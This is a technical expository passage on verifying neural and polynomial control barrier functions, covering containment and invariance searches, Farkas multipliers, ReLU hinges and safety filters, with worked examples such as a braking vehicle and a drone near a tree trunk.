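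A wide margin does not establish safety, because it measures how far the obstacle is from the boundary, and an obstacle deep inside D is also far from the boundary.

A trained network could make this mistake because the obstacle takes up very little of the space. In the drone example in *SEEV*, both position coordinates run from −2 to 2, so the trunk covers about 0.8 per cent of the area. If the 10,000 training samples were spread evenly, only about 80 would fall inside it. The training loss averages over the unsafe samples separately so that the many safe ones do not outweigh them. A second obstacle with a tenth of the radius would contain about one sample, and possibly none.

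A function can also pass the search because the set it defines has no boundary. Suppose b(x) = 1 + max(0, x₂) for the braking vehicle. Since b is positive everywhere, D contains every state, including those beyond the wall, and no state satisfies the constraint b(x) = 0. The solver therefore reports that the problem is infeasible, and software that counts "no counterexample found" as a pass will accept b.

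The solver also reports that the problem is infeasible for b(x) = −1. Since b is negative everywhere, D is empty. It therefore lies inside C, but this is useless because D contains no state for the vehicle to start from. An infeasible problem can therefore mean that every state is in D or that none is, and the verifier has to evaluate b at some state to tell which.

### One point in each piece of the unsafe region

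Evaluating b at a few more states also solves the problem shown by the tree trunk example. A set is connected if it is all in one piece, and any set can be divided into connected pieces. The trunk is one connected piece, and fifty separate trunks would be fifty.

Suppose the search has shown that no unsafe state has b(x) = 0, and let P be one connected piece of the unsafe region. Because b is continuous, it could change sign on P only if it were zero somewhere in P, which the search has ruled out. So b has the same sign on all of P, and P lies either wholly inside D or wholly outside it. Checking the sign of b at one point of P is enough to tell which. If b is positive there, the point is a containment counterexample. If b is negative at one point in every piece, D contains no unsafe state, which proves containment.

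The obvious point to test in the disc around the trunk is its centre, where b = 4. This value immediately refutes containment.

The combined test is exact. If D lies inside C, every unsafe state has b < 0, so both the boundary search and the test points must pass. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) states this equivalence for a connected unsafe set. Such a set does not intersect the candidate set if and only if it does not intersect the candidate set's boundary and has at least one point outside the candidate set.

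They use the same idea for the initial set, the states from which the machine may start. A connected initial set lies inside D if and only if it misses the boundary and has at least one point in the interior of D. The second condition rules out the empty D of the previous example, which contains no starting states. Their description of how to test this condition has a slip, however. They say to pick a point in the initial set and check the sign of the function that defines that set, but this function is positive at every such point by definition. The sign of the barrier function is the one that needs checking.

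The designer can cover the unsafe region with connected sets and test one point in each, instead of working out the region's exact pieces. Obstacles usually come as a list of simple shapes, such as discs and boxes, each of which is connected. If two shapes overlap, the designer tests one more point than necessary, which does no harm. If h is convex, the unsafe region is a single convex piece, so one point is enough.

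The pieces must be counted within the region the verifier examined. For example, a horseshoe-shaped obstacle may have both arms inside the examined box and its bend outside. The obstacle is connected, but b may change sign in the bend, which the verifier has not checked. One arm could then be inside D and the other outside, so each arm needs its own test point. A convex obstacle cannot cause this problem, because the part of it inside a box is also convex.

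### Searching all of D instead

A verifier can avoid the question of pieces by searching the interior as well:

minimise h(x) subject to b(x) ≥ 0.

Containment holds if the minimum is nonnegative and fails if any value is negative, whatever the shape of the unsafe region. For the disc around the trunk, the minimum is −0.04, at the centre, so containment fails. If the problem is infeasible, D is empty and containment holds trivially.

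With a ReLU network, the problem for each activation region changes only slightly, since W̄(S)ᵀx + r̄(S) must now be nonnegative instead of zero. A convex h is still easy to minimise. The search takes more computation because the verifier must now check every region that intersects D, not just those along its boundary.

In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 512 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 512 lines can cut the plane into as many as 131,329 regions. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network of this size for their 2023 paper, its boundary passed through 258. D may contain far fewer regions than the maximum, but a two-dimensional area generally meets many more regions than the curve around it. Searching the boundary and testing one point per obstacle then proves the same thing with far less computation.

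The verifier can also check that b is negative throughout the unsafe region. It only has to examine the regions that meet the obstacle. There may be few of these if the obstacle is as small as the tree trunk, but a great many if it is a wall with half of the state space behind it.

### What the papers define and what they check

The 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues defines containment over all of D. Its exact condition for a valid barrier function is that no activation region contains a state in D but outside C. The minimisation problem, however, covers only states with b(x) = 0. The main theorem still states that a network satisfies the full definition if it passes the checks on the boundary regions and their intersections. The proof assumes that a counterexample has b(x) = 0, so it does not cover counterexamples in the interior of D.

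A small ReLU network shows that the theorem needs another assumption. Let

b(x) = 2 − |x₁| − |x₂|,

which four neurons can compute, since |x₁| = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁). D is a diamond around the tree trunk. The boundary states nearest the trunk are the midpoints of the sides, such as (1, 1), where h = 1.96, so the containment search passes. Now let the drone's velocity be its control, ẋ = u, with each component of u between −1 and 1. At every boundary state it can choose u = 0 and stay where it is, so every invariance check passes too, including those at the corners. The network meets all the conditions of the theorem, but D contains the trunk.

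*SEEV* states the missing assumption. Zhang and colleagues again define a containment counterexample over all of D and search only the boundary. But they assume that the unsafe region and the initial set are each connected, and they search the connected part of the boundary that separates the two. They say this loses no generality because the verifier can repeat the procedure for each connected piece. Fifty trunks and one initial set would require fifty searches, although these may share much of their computation.

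The procedure's first step also supplies the test point. It searches the straight line between an unsafe state with b < 0 and an initial state with b > 0 for a point where b = 0, so the procedure cannot start without such an unsafe state. During training, the verifier runs only after b has the right sign on a set of representative samples, so every obstacle that contains one of those samples contains a suitable state. The disc around the trunk would fail this sign check if at least one sample lay in the trunk. An obstacle that contains no samples would still need its own test point.

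A verifier can miss a counterexample if it searches only part of the boundary. Suppose D is the ring of states between 0.1 and 2 from the centre of the trunk. On its outer edge, h = 3.96, as before. Its inner edge lies inside the trunk, where h = 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A search that starts on the outer edge and moves from each flat piece to its neighbours cannot reach the inner edge, because the two edges do not touch. The procedure in *SEEV* finds the counterexample because a line from the centre of the trunk to an initial state 1.9 away crosses only the inner edge.

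The same procedure can miss a part of D that doesn't affect the machine's safety. Suppose a network is wrongly positive on a small patch in the middle of a large obstacle, far from the initial set. The patch makes the claim D ⊆ C false, but the procedure may search only the boundary between the obstacle and the initial states, find no violation there, and pass the network. Trajectories from the initial set are still safe, because they would have to cross that boundary to reach the patch. Ren and colleagues note more generally that a single connected part of D is enough, provided it contains the initial set, avoids the unsafe set and is forward-invariant. The proof then covers only starting states in that part. A designer who accepts every state with b ≥ 0 as a starting state needs a proof for all of D, and so has to search every part of its boundary.

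### A test on four networks

In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues tried the containment search on four networks, each with one hidden layer. Two were for the drone and the tree trunk, and two were for the Darboux system, a standard test problem with two state variables and no control. Its unsafe region is x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0. For each system, they trained one network to completion and stopped training the other early.

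| System | Hidden neurons | Training | Containment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 20 | completed | passed |
| Darboux | 5 | stopped after 3 epochs | failed |
| Drone and tree trunk | 32 | completed | passed |
| Drone and tree trunk | 10 | stopped after 5 epochs | failed |

Plots of the networks agree with the verdicts. The boundary of the finished Darboux network runs between the initial set and the unsafe region, while the unfinished network's boundary cuts into the unsafe region. For the unfinished drone network, a slice through the state space at a fixed heading shows the boundary overlapping the trunk. The results also suggest that the software used the correct rule and that it is reversed only in the appendix, since the reversed rule would have rejected both finished networks.

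The test confirms that the search can distinguish a good boundary from a bad one, but the test is small and easy. The networks that failed were both smaller and less trained, so the results do not show which difference caused the failures. In both failures the boundary ran through the unsafe region, an error that a boundary search is certain to expose if the solver finds the true minimum. None of the four networks had an obstacle wholly inside D, which the search would have needed a test point to detect.

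## Searching for boundary states that no permitted control can hold

The invariance search looks for a boundary state at which no permitted control keeps the system in D. Unlike the containment search, it depends on how the system moves. We assume for now that b has a gradient at every boundary state, as a smooth function does and as a ReLU network does inside a single activation region. Hinges, where the gradient may jump, need a separate test.

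### The worst state under the best control

At a boundary state x, the rate of change of b under a control u is ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u). It has two parts:

a(x) = ∇b(x)·f(x) and q(x) = ∇b(x)g(x).

The drift term a is the rate at which b changes with no control. Each entry of the row vector q is the amount that one unit of the corresponding control adds to that rate. Under control u, b therefore changes at the rate a + qu.

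A state passes if some u in U makes a + qu at least zero. Only the control that makes it largest matters, because if that one fails, all the others fail too. To find out whether any boundary state fails, the verifier looks for the lowest of these maxima:

minimise over x with b(x) = 0 the value of max over u in U of a(x) + q(x)u.

If the optimum is negative, the state that attains it is a counterexample to invariance. If it is zero or more, every boundary state has a suitable control. In *SEEV*, Zhang and colleagues solve this problem for one activation region at a time, replacing ∇b with the constant slope W̄(S).

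Stopping the outer minimisation too early can miss a real counterexample, while stopping the inner maximisation too early can produce a false one, because the solver may not have found a control that works. A formula for the inner maximum prevents these false counterexamples and leaves an ordinary minimisation. The formula depends on the shape of U.

### Controls with separate limits

Often each control has its own range, |uⱼ| ≤ dⱼ, whatever the others are doing. The sum qu is then largest when every control is at whichever end of its range matches the sign of qⱼ. Control j contributes dⱼ|qⱼ|, and the problem becomes

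minimise a(x) + d₁|q₁(x)| + … + dₘ|qₘ(x)| subject to b(x) = 0.

The sum of absolute values is a 1-norm. For example, if q = (3, −4) and the limits are 1 and 2, the best control is (1, −2), which adds 3·1 + 4·2 = 11 to the rate. *SEEV* gives this reduction for any U that is the image of a cube under a linear map, including skewed boxes.

Brakes are usually stronger than motors, so a control's range may not be symmetric about zero. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) describes each range by its midpoint mⱼ and half-width rⱼ. In the sign convention used here, control j contributes mⱼqⱼ + rⱼ|qⱼ|. If the small vehicle could brake at 1 m/s² but accelerate at only 0.5 m/s², its midpoint would be −0.25 and its half-width 0.75. For q = −1 the formula gives 1, from full braking, and for q = 1 it gives 0.5, from full acceleration.

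Liu also covers a limit on the overall size of the control, ‖u‖ ≤ ū, as for a single engine that can point in any direction. The best control points along q and contributes ū‖q‖. With q = (3, −4) and ū = 1, the contribution is 5, whereas two controls each limited separately to 1 would contribute 7.

The difficulty of the remaining minimisation depends mostly on b. If b is a ReLU network, its gradient is constant on each flat piece, so a and q are linear in x there whenever f and g are. The solver can then replace each |qⱼ| with a new variable that must be at least qⱼ and at least −qⱼ, which turns the problem into a linear program. If b is curved, its gradient varies with x, and even linear dynamics can produce several local minima.

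### Controls with linked limits

Limits can also depend on each other. Two thrusters that share a fuel supply might have to satisfy u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. Such limits have the form Au ≤ c, where each row is one linear inequality. The inner maximum has no simple formula in general, but Zhang and colleagues (2023) eliminate it with Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when linear inequalities have no common solution.

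Fix a boundary state x. It is a counterexample if no u satisfies both

−qu ≤ a and Au ≤ c,

where the first inequality is a + qu ≥ 0 rearranged. Multiply the first inequality by a number y₀ ≥ 0 and each row of the second by its own number zᵢ ≥ 0, then add everything up:

(zᵀA − y₀q)u ≤ y₀a + zᵀc.

Because the multipliers are nonnegative, any u that satisfies the original inequalities also satisfies this one. If the multipliers also satisfy zᵀA = y₀q, the left side is zero for every u. If the right side is then negative, the inequality is false, so no u can satisfy the original inequalities.

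Suppose a = −2, q = −1 and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. The first inequality is then u ≤ −2, and the lower limit is −u ≤ 1. Adding them, each with a multiplier of 1, gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no permitted control works. Anyone can check this by doing the addition.

Farkas' lemma supplies the converse. Whenever no u exists, some choice of multipliers produces such a contradiction. The verifier can therefore search for the state and the multipliers together:

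find x, y₀ ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0 with b(x) = 0, zᵀA = y₀q(x) and y₀a(x) + zᵀc < 0.

The original condition required every control u to fail, which a solver cannot check one control at a time, but a solver can search for the numbers that must exist under the new condition.

The multipliers need a fixed scale, because multiplying them all by ten makes the right side ten times as negative. Liu uses a version of the lemma for strict inequalities and requires the multipliers to add up to 1. If U is not empty, the verifier can set y₀ = 1 instead. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest value of a + zᵀc then equals the inner maximum, which is −1 in the example.

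The multipliers are most useful when one control has to satisfy several conditions at once. If one condition requires u ≤ −0.5 and another requires u ≥ 0.5, checking each with its own formula would pass both, even though no single u satisfies them together. Liu therefore uses Farkas' lemma to check that a single control can both keep a system safe and move it towards its resting point.

### Unlimited control

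If u can be any vector, almost every boundary state passes. When some entry qᵢ is not zero, the control uᵢ = −a/qᵢ, with the others at zero, makes the rate exactly zero. Only states with q = 0 can fail, because there the control has no immediate effect on b. The problem becomes

minimise a(x) subject to b(x) = 0 and q(x) = 0.

In *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, Clark (2021) requires that no state simultaneously satisfy b = 0, ∇b·g = 0 and ∇b·f < 0. For the braking vehicle, b = h fails even this lenient test because q is zero everywhere and a = −x₂ is negative at the wall for any forward speed.

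For polynomial f, g and b, an algebraic identity can prove that no counterexample exists. It has the form

ηb + θ₁q₁ + … + θₘqₘ + s₀ − s₁a + a²ʳ = 0 for all x,

where r is a whole number, η and the θᵢ are any polynomials, and s₀ and s₁ are sums of squares. At a counterexample b and q would be zero and a negative. The terms with η and θᵢ would vanish, s₀ and −s₁a would be at least zero, and a²ʳ would be positive, so the total could not be zero. A theorem called the Positivstellensatz guarantees that such an identity exists whenever there is no counterexample. Clark prints s₀ with a minus sign, which must be a slip, because s₀ = a²ʳ with all the other polynomials at zero would then certify every b.

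*A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2022) extends this approach to semi-algebraic sets, which are sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. It also gives sufficient conditions for a continuous safe policy to exist. Such conditions are useful because the control −a/qᵢ can grow without limit as qᵢ approaches zero. For the same reason, passing the check with unlimited control is no evidence that a machine with real motors can stay safe.

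### Controls with only two settings

The min–max problem can also give a false pass if U has gaps. *Viscosity CBFs* (2025) gives an example in which the control can only be −1 or +1, like a thruster that always fires at full power in one direction or the other. D is the disc of radius 1, with b(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Inside the disc, x₁ stays constant and x₂ changes at the rate u.

No permitted control can keep the system in the disc from the boundary state (1, 0), yet that state passes the test. Every boundary state passes, because the largest rate of change of b there is 2|x₂|, which is never negative. From (1, 0), x₁ stays at 1 while the system is in the disc, and (1, 0) is the only state in the disc with x₁ = 1, so the system can remain in the disc only by standing still. That requires u = 0, which is not permitted.

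The search misses this because a linear function has the same maximum over the two points −1 and +1 as over the whole interval between them. It therefore gives the same result for the two-setting thruster as for one with adjustable power, which could use u = 0. Boxes, balls and sets defined by Au ≤ c are convex, so they have no such gaps.

### Boundary states where the gradient is zero

All these tests use b only through its gradient, so they don't work where the gradient is zero. In the earlier example with ẋ = −1 and b(x) = x³, the boundary state 0 passes even though the system moves left out of D.

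Adding a control would not expose the mistake, because q would also be zero for any g. A vanishing gradient therefore always produces a pass. The mistake comes from the formula used to define D. The function b(x) = x defines the same set but has slope 1 at the boundary, so the test value is −1 and the verifier correctly rejects the set.

Checking the barrier condition ḃ ≥ −α(b) throughout D may not help either. If α(s) = 3s^(2/3), which is strictly increasing and zero at zero, then ḃ = −3x² satisfies the condition with equality at every state in D. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* requires α to be locally Lipschitz, which excludes this α because its slope is infinite at zero.

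Clark applies the gradient form of Nagumo's theorem without stating that the gradient must be nonzero. Ames and colleagues state this condition and note that an earlier publication of their safety theorem omitted it, although the proof relied on it. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the condition part of the definition of a control barrier function. A verifier can test the condition by minimising ‖∇b(x)‖ over b(x) = 0 and checking that the minimum is positive. Inside a single activation region, it only has to check that W̄(S) is nonzero.

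### A braking rule that the brakes cannot keep

The second braking rule, b(x) = 1 − x₁ − max(0, x₂), requires the distance to the wall in metres to be at least the forward speed in metres per second. It passed the containment search. Where x₂ > 0, its gradient is (−1, −1), so a = −x₂ and q = −1. With |u| ≤ 1, the inner maximum is

−x₂ + 1,

which the vehicle attains by braking fully. The maximum is lowest at top speed, where it is −1, so (−1, 2) is an invariance counterexample. There a = −2 and q = −1, the values in the Farkas example.

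At 2 m/s, the distance to the wall shrinks by 2 metres per second, but full braking reduces the speed by only 1 m/s per second. The distance therefore falls below the speed at once. The same happens at every boundary state with a speed above 1 m/s. With brakes twice as strong, the maximum would be −x₂ + 2, which is not negative at any speed up to the top speed, so this piece of the boundary would pass.

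The vehicle doesn't hit the wall, however. If it brakes fully from (−1, 2), its motion is as follows.

| Time (s) | Distance to the wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.5 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vehicle leaves D, stays in the safe region C, and stops exactly at the wall. The counterexample refutes the claim that D is forward-invariant, but it does not show that the state is dangerous or that the controller is bad.

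Every state in this D is savable. The stopping distance x₂²/2 is never more than x₂ at speeds up to 2 m/s, so D lies inside the largest invariant set, b* ≥ 0. A subset of an invariant set need not be invariant, so a designer who shrinks a valid set to be cautious can make it invalid. Clark poses the weaker problem of checking that a set lies inside the viability kernel, and this D would pass that check. But the vehicle would then need a controller based on a different function, because the function that defines D cannot be used to choose a control once b is negative.

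### One fixed policy or any permitted control

If the machine will always run a known policy μ, the verifier can put μ(x) in place of u and minimise

∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)μ(x)) subject to b(x) = 0.

This test has no inner maximum to remove. If a candidate passes it and μ respects the control limits, the candidate also passes the test for the existence of a control, since μ(x) is one that works, but passing the existence test does not guarantee passing this one.

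In the drone and tree trunk example, Zhang and colleagues trained a barrier function b with 32 hidden neurons and used dReal to check it against the nominal policy, the steering rule used in training. dReal rejected it and returned the state (−0.20, 0, −0.73), where the first two numbers are the position and the third is the heading in radians. At this state, b falls at a rate of 1.30 under the nominal policy but rises at a rate of 0.0095 with no steering.

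The drone is at the edge of the trunk but heading away from it. The nominal policy's formula gives a turn of about 1.4 radians per second here, which swings the drone back towards a path along the side of the trunk. Flying straight on is enough to keep b from falling, so the state passes the test for the existence of a control. The network also passed Zhang and colleagues' own verification.

The reported state is slightly inside D, with b = 0.0033, rather than exactly on the boundary. The barrier condition allows b to fall slowly there, but it allows a rate of 1.30 only if α(0.0033) ≥ 1.30. For α(b) = kb, k would have to be at least about 400. The example is one state of one network, so it shows that the two tests can disagree but not how often they do.

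The right test depends on what will run on the machine. If the drone flies with the nominal policy alone, dReal's result is a valid objection, because that policy may take the drone out of D. The existence test supports a different claim, that from every state in D some control signal keeps the system in D for all time. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls this property control invariance. To make use of it, the machine needs a program that finds such controls.

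That program can make the fixed-policy test impractical. In *SEEV*, Zhang and colleagues could not apply two general-purpose solvers, dReal and Z3, to their spacecraft because these solvers need an explicit formula for its motion under control. The spacecraft gets its commands by solving an optimisation problem at each instant, which is difficult to write as a formula.

### The safety filter and its rate function

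A safety filter takes the command μ(x) that another policy proposes and changes it as little as possible:

minimise ‖u − μ(x)‖² subject to ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x)) and u ∈ U.

The state is known at run time, so u is the only unknown. When linear inequalities define U, the problem is a quadratic program, meaning that its objective is quadratic in u and its constraints are linear. Computers solve small quadratic programs quickly. Ames and colleagues note that without control limits the solution has a closed form. Let s = a + qμ + α(b). If s ≥ 0, the proposed command already meets the condition and the filter leaves it unchanged. If s < 0 and q is not zero, the filter subtracts sqᵀ/‖q‖² from the command, which is the smallest change that raises s to zero.

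The rate function α determines how early the filter intervenes. Suppose the braking vehicle uses b*, is 2 metres from the wall and moves forward at 1.5 m/s, so b* = 0.875. The driver asks for full acceleration.

| Rate function | Acceleration after filtering (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| α(b) = 0.5b | −0.71 |
| α(b) = b | −0.42 |
| α(b) = 2b | 0.17 |
| α(b) = 4b | 1 (unchanged) |

Without α, the condition would be ḃ ≥ 0 at every state. For b*, this would require full braking at any forward speed, even a kilometre from the wall. As *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* explains, this stricter condition makes every set b ≥ s inside D invariant, so the vehicle could never use up any of its spare distance. With α, only D has to be invariant. If α(b) = kb, for example, b can shrink towards zero but never falls below b(0)e^(−kt).

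The same condition applies outside D, where α(b) is negative, so b must rise. Ames and colleagues point out that this drives the system back into D after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. But the boundary search does not check whether any permitted control can make b rise there. For b*, none can while the vehicle moves forward, because even full braking only keeps b* constant.

### When the filter has no permitted control inside D

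The boundary search tests the filter's condition only where b = 0. Further inside D, b may have to fall faster than the chosen α allows, and the filter's problem then has no solution. Consider

ẋ = 10x(1 − x²) with b(x) = 1 − x²,

where D = [−1, 1] and the control has no effect on x. The system stands still at both boundary states, so ḃ = 0 there and the search passes. D really is forward-invariant, since trajectories inside it approach 1 or −1 without crossing.

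At x = 0.5, b is 0.75 and its rate of change is −3.75. With α(b) = b, the filter requires a rate of at least −0.75, so no control satisfies it. With α(b) = 20b, it requires a rate of at least −15, which −3.75 satisfies. In general, ḃ = −20x²b and x² is at most 1 in D, so α(b) = 20b works at every state in D. With α(b) = b, the condition fails wherever |x| is more than about 0.22, which is most of D.

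Konda and colleagues showed that, for a fixed policy, some α works throughout D under mild conditions. Ames and colleagues report a similar result for systems with a choice of control, provided D is closed and bounded. If D is unbounded, such an α may not exist. For example, let b(x) = x₁, with ẋ₁ = −x₁x₂² and ẋ₂ = 0. The set x₁ ≥ 0 is invariant, but where b = 1 the rate of change of b is −x₂², which has no lower limit, so no value of α(1) is large enough.

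To verify a filter with a particular α, the search has to cover D's interior as well:

minimise over x with b(x) ≥ 0 the value of max over u in U of a(x) + q(x)u + α(b(x)).

The added term does not contain u, so the formulas for boxes, balls and linear limits still apply. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (Zhang, Kazma and colleagues, 2026) includes this stronger requirement in its definition of a valid barrier function, so at every state in D, some control must satisfy the condition for the given α.

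In their simulation of a wind turbine, the barrier condition at some point conflicts with an algebraic constraint that the turbine's states must always satisfy. The filter's problem then has no solution, and b, which started at 0.130, falls to about −0.106, so the turbine enters the unsafe region. The cause is the algebraic constraint rather than a badly chosen α, but in either case the filter returns no command and the machine needs a fallback.

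A designer could try to avoid the problem by making α very steep. The filter would then intervene only near the boundary, which leaves less room for error when a computer holds each command until its next sample.

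## Corners of the boundary when the barrier function is a ReLU network

The invariance search relies on the gradient of b, which may not exist at the hinges of a ReLU network. Hinges make up almost none of the boundary (in the plane, they usually meet it only at isolated points), so a random sample of boundary states will practically never include one. But a set can pass the search at every boundary state that is not on a hinge and still not be invariant.

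### A diamond that passes on all four sides

In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with the diamond from the earlier example,

b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|

and the dynamics ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, where u can be any number. The state leaves this diamond at the top, (0, 1), whatever the control, but the gradient test misses this. On each side of the diamond both entries of the gradient are 1 or −1, so q, the effect of one unit of control on b's rate of change, is also 1 or −1. With unlimited control only states with q = 0 can fail, so all four sides pass.

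But the two upper sides need very different controls. On the right, ḃ = −u − 5x₂, so u must be at most −5x₂. On the left, ḃ = u + 2x₁ − 5x₂, so u must be at least 5x₂ − 2x₁. Near the top, u must be about −5 or less on the right side and about 5 or more on the left. At the top, the velocity is (u, 5), which points out of the diamond for every u.

A controller that meets Nagumo's condition on the sides of the diamond only delays the exit. From (0.1, 0.9), the control u = −5x₂ keeps b at zero, so the state slides up the side and reaches the top corner in about 0.02 seconds. A stronger push to the left moves the state into the interior, but x₂ keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues point out that every state in the diamond with x₂ above 1/5 eventually leaves, because −x₁ + 5x₂ is positive there for any x₁ up to 1. No controller can therefore keep the state in the diamond from much of the interior,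 yet only the top and bottom corners of the boundary fail Nagumo's condition.

The paper attributes the failure to the change of sign in q, but a corner fails only if the drift also leaves no control that works for both sides. If the second equation were ẋ₂ = −x₁ − 5x₂, q would still change sign at the top, but u = 0 would move the state straight down into the diamond.

Assigning the network a slope at the kink does not solve the problem in general. Training software usually sets the slope of max(0, z) at z = 0 to 0. Ren and colleagues criticise earlier verifiers for relying on such a slope, because the theorem those verifiers apply requires b to be continuously differentiable. For example, a network can write b(x) = x as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). With ẋ = −1, the state leaves the set x ≥ 0 at 0, but the software computes a slope of 0 there, so the boundary state passes the check.

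### The tangent cone, one region at a time

Nagumo's theorem requires the tangent cone, not a gradient, and Zhang and colleagues derive this cone exactly for a ReLU network. Close to a boundary state x, D consists of one polyhedral piece for each activation region that contains x. The distance from a nearby point to D is the smallest of its distances to these pieces, so a direction is in the tangent cone of D exactly when it is in the tangent cone of at least one piece.

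To describe a piece's cone, call a neuron unstable at x if its input there is exactly zero. Let pᵢ(S) be the slope of neuron i's input on the region with activation pattern S. A velocity v is in the cone of that region's piece if

- pᵢ(S)ᵀv ≥ 0 for every unstable neuron i that is active in S,
- pᵢ(S)ᵀv ≤ 0 for every unstable neuron i that is inactive in S, and
- W̄(S)ᵀv ≥ 0.

The first two conditions require the velocity to point into the region or along its edge, and the third requires that b not decrease in that direction. A hinge state passes if, for some adjoining region S, some permitted control u gives a velocity v = f(x) + g(x)u that meets all three.

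At the top of the diamond, the region on the right requires u ≥ 0 to keep the velocity inside and u ≤ −5 to keep b from falling. The region on the left requires u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5. Neither pair of constraints has a solution, so the top is an invariance counterexample.

One region is enough because a machine takes only one direction out of a corner. Suppose a conveyor carries a robot north at 0.5 m/s towards a pointed obstacle that occupies the states with x₂ > |x₁|. The robot can move sideways at up to 1 m/s, so ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = 0.5 and |u| ≤ 1. Let b(x) = |x₁| − x₂. To the right of the tip at (0, 0), the robot needs u ≥ 0.5, and to the left it needs u ≤ −0.5. No control satisfies both conditions, but the tip correctly passes because the robot can avoid the obstacle by moving to either side.

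### The program for a hinge

For a hinge where the regions S₁, …, S_r meet, Zhang and colleagues give the search in *SEEV* as another min–max problem:

minimise over x the largest value of W̄(S_l)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u), subject to b(x) = 0 and x ∈ X̄(S₁) ∩ … ∩ X̄(S_r).

The inner maximum is over all the adjoining regions S_l and, for each region, over the permitted controls that keep the velocity inside that region. A negative optimum gives a counterexample. For the top of the diamond, the optimum is −5, which u = 0 attains in both regions.

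The 2023 paper removes the inner maximum with Farkas multipliers, the weights that combine inequalities into a contradiction. For each region, write its three conditions together with the control limits Au ≤ c as one list of inequalities, Θ_l(x)u ≤ Λ_l(x). The search then becomes:

find x and y₁, …, y_r ≥ 0 with b(x) = 0, y_lᵀΘ_l(x) = 0 and y_lᵀΛ_l(x) < 0 for every l,

where x must again lie in all the adjoining regions. A counterexample needs a separate contradiction for each region, because one workable region would be enough for the state to pass. At the top of the diamond, the right region gives −u ≤ 0 and u ≤ −5, which add up to 0 ≤ −5. The left region gives u ≤ 0 and −u ≤ −5, which add up to the same contradiction.

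As printed, the paper's Θ_l and Λ_l leave out the rows for the control limits, although their stated size and the proof include them. Anyone who implements the printed version would accept hinges that need stronger controls than the machine has. The hinge program is also harder than the one for a single region, because it multiplies the unknown state by the unknown multipliers even when f is linear and g is constant. In that case, a single region without control limits needs only a linear program.

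A quick test often avoids it. The hinge passes if a single permitted control keeps b from falling under the slope of every adjoining region. These regions cover every direction, so the velocity must point into one of them or along its edge, and b does not fall there. With unlimited control, the hinge passes if some entry of q has the same sign in every region, since a large enough control of that sign works for all of them. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since it rejects the tip of the pointed obstacle.

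Zhang and colleagues illustrate the sign test with a second network, which they trained for the diamond's dynamics and report as verified. Four regions meet at its hinge (−0.19, 2.91), and the values of q in them are −0.0455, −0.053, −0.025 and −0.033. All four are negative, so a sufficiently large negative u works in every region. But no set that contains this state and lies inside C, the disc of radius 3, can be invariant under the printed dynamics. At the point of such a set where x₂ is largest, x₂ is at least 2.91 and is still increasing under any control. The coordinates may be in the wrong order, since a strong enough control can keep the system in the disc if it starts from (2.91, −0.19).

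A safety filter based on a ReLU network also has to handle hinges at run time. The 2023 paper's filter solves one quadratic program for each adjoining region and applies whichever solution is closest to the proposed command. Zhang and colleagues tried this filter with the diamond and the second network, using a nominal controller that steers the system from (0, 0.1) to the origin. With the diamond, the filter could not satisfy its constraints at (0, 1). They report that the trajectory stayed in the safe region with the second network.

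### A braking rule that passes

The second braking rule failed at speeds above 1 m/s because the brakes could not reduce the speed as fast as the distance to the wall shrank. A third candidate requires twice the distance at each forward speed:

b(x) = 1 − x₁ − 2·max(0, x₂).

On the boundary b = 0, the distance to the wall is 2·max(0, x₂), which is never negative, so no boundary state is unsafe. The unsafe region beyond the wall is connected and contains states with b < 0, so b < 0 throughout it and containment holds. Where x₂ > 0, ḃ = −x₂ − 2u, and full braking raises this to 2 − x₂, which is nonnegative up to the top speed of 2. Where x₂ < 0, ḃ = −x₂, which is positive for every control.

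The remaining hinge is at (1, 0), where the vehicle is at rest at the wall. The state's time derivative there is (0, u), so the unstable neuron's input, x₂, changes at the rate u.

| Region | Keeps the velocity inside | Keeps b from falling | Controls that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ 0 | u ≥ 0 | −2u ≥ 0 | u = 0 |
| x₂ ≤ 0 | u ≤ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | −1 ≤ u ≤ 0 |

The hinge passes because the vehicle can stand still or back away. This candidate is the first of the three to pass both searches. It is cautious, keeping the vehicle 4 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, twice the distance the vehicle needs to stop.

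### One fixed policy needs no separate hinge check

When the policy is fixed, the dynamics reduce to ẋ = F(x), so each state has one velocity. Ren and colleagues (AAAI 2026) prove that a verifier can then ignore hinges and check only the regions, provided it picks the right ones.

A linear region is a polyhedron with as many dimensions as the state, on which b(x) = wᵢᵀx + rᵢ. It is called valid if the plane wᵢᵀx + rᵢ = 0 either cuts through its interior or contains one of its facets, the flat faces with one dimension fewer than the region. With two state variables, the boundary of D runs through a valid region or along one of its edges, so a region that the boundary touches only at a corner is not valid.

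The theorem assumes that F is locally Lipschitz, that b is zero exactly on the boundary of D and positive exactly in its interior, and that D is the closure of a non-empty interior, so that it has no stray points or filaments. Then D is forward-invariant if and only if, for every valid region,

wᵢᵀF(x) ≥ 0 at every state x in the region with b(x) = 0.

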